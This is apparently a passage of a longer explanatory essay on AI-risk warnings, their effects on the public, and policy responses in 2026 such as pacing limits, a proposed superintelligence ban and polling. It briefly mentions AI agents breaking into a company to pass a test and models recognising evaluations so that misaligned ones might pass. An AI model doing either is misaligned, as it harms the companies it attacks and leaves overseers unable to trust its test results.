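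Climate change is the closest comparison. In small British studies published in 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images caught people's attention but also left many feeling distant from the problem or powerless. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment that tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Doom-laden messages increased people's willingness to share climate information online more than any other approach. But none of the approaches increased the effort people put into a dull task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. If AI is similar, frightening posts will spread quickly but produce much less action than the size of their audience would suggest.

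### Does crying wolf stop people listening?

Even an effective warning may do harm later if the danger doesn't appear. In theory, forecasters should warn less often if false alarms reduce the public's trust in them. Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms have this effect, because about three quarters of the warnings in the United States are false alarms and the share differs from place to place.

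Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. They controlled for the strength of the tornado and the kind of place it hit, but they couldn't observe whether people ignored the warnings.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in four surveys, published in 2019, and found that people believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. A county's real false-alarm rate was unrelated to whether its residents said they would take shelter. Unexpectedly, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they would. People don't necessarily do what they tell a pollster they will, so the evidence on deaths probably deserves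 more weight. But the cry-wolf effect is evidently smaller and less reliable than the fable suggests.

The problem could be worse for AI warnings. A single agency issues every tornado warning, and each one expires within an hour or so. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people with different records, and the public may hold all of them responsible for the worst prediction. Many of these warnings also have no expiry date, so critics can call them false at any time and defenders can always say the predicted harm is still to come. Coxon at least refers to the end of the decade, which gives people a date to check.

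### AI's own false alarms

Some warnings were justified even though nothing came of them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and held back the largest version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had to wait only about nine months, though the caution looks quaint now because GPT-2 is weak by today's standards. OpenAI had also said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Newspapers were less restrained, and many people remember OpenAI as having called its model too dangerous to release.

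The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause is harder to judge. Amodei considers it premature, and companies have since released models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. The signatories were wrong about the timing if they thought the next models might escape human control, but the absence of a disaster doesn't refute them if they wanted time to write safety rules before such models existed. No company paused, so nobody knows what good or harm a pause would have done.

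Geoffrey Hinton made a clearer mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. His remark was about jobs, not catastrophe, but it shows why the harm a precaution can do matters. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would have waited longer for their scans.

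| Warning | What happened | Cost of the caution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could flood the internet with fakes (2019) | Little misuse by the full release | About nine months' delay | A cheap precaution |
| Pause training beyond GPT-4 (2023) | No catastrophe from the next models | None, because nobody paused | Probably premature |
| Stop training radiologists (2016) | Hospitals still needed them | A worse shortage of doctors, had schools obeyed | An error |

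A fair record would also include warnings that proved right, such as the predictions that came true in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who remembers only the false alarms will trust the next warning too little.

### Anxiety, fatalism and violence

Warnings can hurt people who have no way of acting on them, but there is little good evidence on how much distress AI causes. In 2024 Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues at King Saud University reported in *Frontiers in Psychiatry* that 96 per cent of 300 people surveyed had a fear of death connected with AI. A figure that high is probably due more to the questionnaire than to how afraid people were. The experiments on AI warnings measured opinions within a single session, so they can't show whether the warnings caused distress afterwards.

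Young people's feelings about climate change suggest how warnings about AI could affect people. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried, 45 per cent said their feelings affected their daily lives, and 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey doesn't show that warnings caused the distress, because young people also experience floods and heat themselves. AI has done no harm as visible as these, so anxiety about it would depend more on what people hear.

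Fatalism can also lead to bad decisions. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. This is consistent with his near-certainty, but most alarmed people would be making a mistake if they copied him. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone before she retires should value her pension about 10 per cent less. Even at the Harvard audience's average of 57 per cent, which included outcomes that people survive, she would have at least a 43 per cent chance of needing the money. By the same reasoning, most ordinary plans, such as finishing a degree or having children, are still worth making despite a serious risk of catastrophe.

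A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI allegedly threatened to harm the company's staff. The group, which says it is committed to non-violence, had alerted the police. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, hurting nobody. Prosecutors say the man was carrying a document that discussed humanity's extinction by AI.

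Other cases have a weaker connection. American prosecutors have charged people linked to a small group known as the Zizians with killing a landlord in California and a border agent in Vermont. Fear of AI was part of what brought some of the group together, but neither victim had anything to do with the technology, and the group had many other preoccupations.

These are very few of the many millions of people who have heard the warnings, and they don't make the warnings less true. But a speaker who says that named individuals are about to kill everyone should foresee that an unstable listener may take it as a reason to attack those individuals. Violence would fail to stop the work, because other researchers would carry it on, and it would turn the public against the people calling for caution. Speakers who use language as strong as Coxon's "gambling with our lives" can say this plainly while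 barely weakening their message.

### What an honest warning contains

A warning that people can judge and use should include how sure the speaker is, how the harm would come about, and what would reduce it. The warnings of September 2026 were mostly incomplete. Hubinger gave a probability and a time limit but didn't explain how everyone would die or what his readers should do. Pachocki and Coxon gave no probabilities.

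An honest warning might read: "AI agents have already broken into a company to try to pass a test. More capable agents could do the same to power grids or banks, and people might not be able to stop them. I think there is about a 5 per cent chance that this will end in catastrophe within my lifetime, though informed people's estimates range from 0.1 to 20 per cent. Companies should never run such tests with the monitors switched off, and the law should require them to report when something goes wrong."

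Speakers may fear that admitting so much doubt will make people stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 5,780 people, on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Trust fell only slightly when they gave a numerical range instead of a single figure, and fell more when they said vaguely that the figure was uncertain. None of those ranges was as wide as 0.1 to 20 per cent, so trust may fall more with AI. But speakers gain little by exaggerating if moderate fear persuades people about as well as extreme fear does.

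Honesty also limits which message a campaigner can choose. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. This is fine if the campaigner cares about those harms and the rules would help with them. But if she cares only about extinction, she is hiding her reasons from the people she wants to persuade, and they may feel cheated when they find out.

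Warnings can also mislead people about what the recommended action will achieve. Frightening warnings seem to work better when people believe they can do something, so campaigners have a motive to promise that a signature or a phone call will make the world safe. A truthful campaigner would say that one person's help is small, adds up only if many others join in, and might not be enough even then.

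## What an alarmed public can ask for and do

Someone alarmed about AI can support anything from a permanent ban on superintelligence to a company's promise to wait two weeks. Each response depends on a particular view of the danger, and several would require greater sacrifices than their names suggest.

### Slowing down

Amodei's September essay, which warned that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet, also set out a three-step plan. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. This is the only step to which the essay committed Anthropic. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.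 Governments would have to help, presumably because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

The plan assumes that the danger is serious but that researchers could greatly reduce it with an extra year or two. Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

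He also proposes five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies with the most capable models. The details below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and from a two-part commentary by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, which begins with Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
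|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or a training run | Agreed in October to an assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of employees | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Waits 14 days |
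| Pacing | No training or release above set capability levels without matching safety | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, so the company could drop them. "Testing and auditing" also sounds milder than it is. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the second part of his commentary, that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train a model, because an agency could stop a company from building one even if no danger was imminent.

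The speed limit, the newest idea, makes a company wait before using a new model to make future models more capable. The company may use the model for safety work during the wait. This limits how often AI can improve its successor. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. Neither wait matters much while a generation takes many months to build, but both would if that time shrank to days.

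The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits come to 84 days, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits Amodei recommends come to between 12 and 18 months. Only his recommendation would therefore give researchers roughly the extra year he says they need. These totals are upper limits, because the company can continue its research with the older model while it waits.

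Other critics object to the reasoning behind the plan. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask its rivals for the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead this other race, and so pushes its rivals to run both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause.

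In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why anyone would let the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. This is a fair objection to voluntary promises, but a weaker one to the November proposals, which would give an agency power over Anthropic too. It applies better to OpenAI. Hours after Amodei's sequel came out, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. According to Parekh, they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement.

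### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger proposal on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. A new federal department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any such system. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

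The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this means systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The pause would therefore cover commercial models that are ordinary by 2026 standards. It would begin at once and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules, which could take months or many years.

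The definition of superintelligence is also broad. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", without specifying which humans. If the standard is an average person, some existing products may already qualify, and a ban meant for future technology would require destroying them. Legislators could fix this by setting a higher threshold, but they would then have less warning before a company crossed it.

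A ban on superintelligence makes most sense to people who think it would probably be disastrous, or who see no need to hurry towards its benefits. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban it, says that on the present path "the most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A ban also has to work outside the United States. Sanders points to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union, though inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing.

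Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Independent standards

Independent safety standards are much more popular. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet them "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. But the phrase can describe very different policies. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal institute publish guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, and Common Dreams notes that these would be voluntary. Amodei's proposal would let an agency halt a training run.

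The cost of standards depends on what they require. A company can follow some rules without understanding how its models work internally, such as keeping its monitors on during hacking tests, having someone else check that the test network is isolated, and reporting incidents within a few days. These modest rules would have made a difference in the Hugging Face attack and the case of the false tip in Philadelphia. They appeal to people who think most of the danger comes from carelessness.

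A standard for the model itself is much harder to write, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, since no advanced model could pass. If regulators accepted good test results instead, a misaligned model might pass easily.

### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, would put more effort into helping society withstand AI's failures. They recommend early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They would also encourage defenders to use AI, such as to find software flaws before criminals do. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

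Much of this would be worth doing even if they are wrong about how fast AI will spread. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent caused it. But the word "resilience" obscures how expensive this would be. Hospitals, water companies and local governments would have to pay for backups and staff, often to protect themselves from products that other companies profit from. Resilience also assumes that people can recover from each harm, so it offers little protection against an AI that could defeat everyone at once.

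### Pressing on

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the chief executives called for one. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he conceded some regulation was necessary but gave no details. His main argument was that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) also quotes him as saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". On the Monday he called their concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", Global News reported. Vice President Vance suspected a "Trojan Horse", according to The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares news coverage. He presumably meant the warnings were a cover for regulation the companies wanted.

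Competition with China is the strongest of these reasons. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead, and a one-year pause by the United States alone would use up all of it. Competition is therefore a strong argument against a long American pause, but a very weak one against rules that would delay companies by only days, such as a requirement to keep monitors on.

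The argument for winning the race to superintelligence also assumes that the winner could control what it built. If companies can't yet align superintelligence, the first country to build it might lose control of it. The phrase "winning the race" leaves out this possibility, much as "pausing until it is safe" leaves out the chance that the pause never ends.

Each side also suspects that a slowdown would help the other. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the idea an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. This mistrust makes an agreement difficult but not hopeless. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step, but it suggests that neither government believes the danger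 is entirely a hoax.

### What the public says it wants

When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Public First's poll for *Politico* earlier in September, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue.

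The results probably differ mainly because the polls offered different options. When a poll asks only about pausing or continuing, many people who would like AI to slow down have to pick one of the two, and some of them evidently pick the pause. A politician could therefore say that nearly half the country wants to stop, or that less than a third does. It is safer to say that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly but disagree about how much.

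None of these questions specify how long the delay would last. "Until their safety can be evaluated" could mean six weeks to someone who trusts today's tests and several decades to someone who doesn't. A more useful poll would ask one group whether they would accept a delay of two months, another group one year, and a third group ten years. If support were almost as high for ten years as for two months, the answers would probably reflect people's general feeling about AI more than their choice of a particular policy.

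### Did the outcry change anything?

Public concern may not have caused all of the many developments in the twelve weeks after Coxon's resignation, since some were already under way. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the superintelligence ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Amodei had called for compulsory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In his September essay, he said he had changed his mind about the pace because of the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face; he didn't cite public opinion. The attack could have caused both the public's alarm and the companies' new caution.

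Public pressure probably helped to produce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump brought the leading AI companies together to sign it on 29 September, 15 days after he called the danger a hoax, and little else had changed in that time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it. The accord may also have helped the companies and the government to avoid something stricter.

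Public concern also seems to have made politicians act faster. Ten days after Coxon's post, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up an existing state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti adds that several possible presidential candidates rushed out AI plans in the same weeks.

It is harder to explain what the companies did. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Altman postponed its stock-market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic announced its delays in late November, after its shares had fallen below their opening price. The shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Fear of another incident, pressure from staff, the hope of avoiding regulation and the wish to reassure investors could all have contributed. The open letter of 2023, a rough comparison, also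 attracted wide attention, but it did not follow a serious incident, and no company paused. This suggests that public alarm has more effect when a serious incident has already frightened the companies.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The election wasn't a vote on superintelligence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had ranked living costs well above AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

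Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (not the London polling firm), which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer reported that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But such groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so their success rate doesn't show what the money achieved.

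The result changes what the public can get, whatever caused it. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### What one person can do

Some actions could change the risk for everyone, while others change only what happens to the person who takes them.

| Action | Could it reduce the risk itself? | Could it reduce the person's own exposure? | Cost to the person |
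|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Yes, with a tiny chance of being decisive | No | An hour or so |
| Contacting a representative | Yes, mostly on less prominent bills | No | Minutes to hours |
| Supporting an organisation | Yes, if its policy is a good one | No | Whatever she gives |
| Changing jobs | Yes, and perhaps the most | No | Often large |
| Buying rural property | No | Yes, in some catastrophes | Very large |

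A vote can do more good than its small chance of deciding an election suggests. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that voters in a few closely contested states had about a 1-in-10-million chance. Suppose electing the better candidate would reduce a 5 per cent risk that everyone dies by a thousandth of its size. A vote for that candidate in one of those states would then save 0.04 lives in expectation. For a voter who is only 55 per cent sure which candidate is better, the figure is a tenth of that, because she has a 45 per cent chance of backing the worse one.

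Contacting a representative can also work. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying. Those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The effect would probably be smaller in Congress on a subject as heavily lobbied as AI. But few people seem to have tried, despite the huge audience for Coxon's post, so one thoughtful letter may stand out. Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to election candidates, had 833 signatures in mid-October, and Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 271 a month earlier.

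Donations let people fund specialist work they can't do themselves, such as testing models or drafting laws. Donors need to check which response an organisation supports, because a group that wants a ban and one that wants resilience may spend their donations opposing each other.

Changing jobs could have the largest effect, since the field is still small. Only three METR investigators went to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. People can also do useful work outside AI companies, such as screening DNA orders, protecting power grids or advising legislators. Someone who refuses a job at an AI company usually makes less difference than she hopes, because another person takes it. The effect of refusing depends on how differently the two would have behaved in the job.

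Private preparation doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. It can protect a person from some kinds of disaster, such as a long blackout, but not from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Suppose someone faces a 5 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a third of that risk comes from events that are easier to survive in the countryside. If moving to a remote house halved that third, her total risk would fall to about 4.2 per cent. But she would probably drive more, on roads deadlier than city streets, and live further from a hospital. A few weeks' supply of food, water and medicine provides some of the same protection for far less money, and is also useful in a storm.

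### When to become more or less alarmed

An alarmed person should be able to say, preferably in advance, what would change her mind. A useful sign is something outsiders can observe and is much more likely to appear if the danger is growing than if it is shrinking.

| What to watch | Reason for more alarm | Reason for less alarm |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up keeps growing | It levels off, even as AI does more of the work |
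| Incidents | Agents cause serious harm in ordinary use, with safeguards on | Serious incidents become rarer while agents do longer tasks |
| Alignment tests | Models pass, but more often recognise the test | Models also behave well when they don't suspect a test |
| Outside evaluators | A company limits their access or delays their reports | They publish bad news and the company acts on it |
| Waiting periods | Companies drop them when a rival gets ahead | Companies lengthen them, or the law does |
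| Biology trials | Newer models clearly help novices | A larger trial again finds little benefit |

The first sign has to be measured with care. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though it is easy to count. METR found a much smaller effect in November, when Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. If that speedup rose from two times to four, a year of research would produce what would take four years without AI, and regulators would have much less time to react to each new model.

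Some popular signs, such as another frightening essay from a chief executive or a month without an incident, are nearly useless.

An early test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start training its delayed model. Amodei has promised to wait longer if he isn't satisfied with its safety and security. If training starts on time, the public will need to hear from the outside evaluators whether the work was finished or the company was unwilling to wait any longer.
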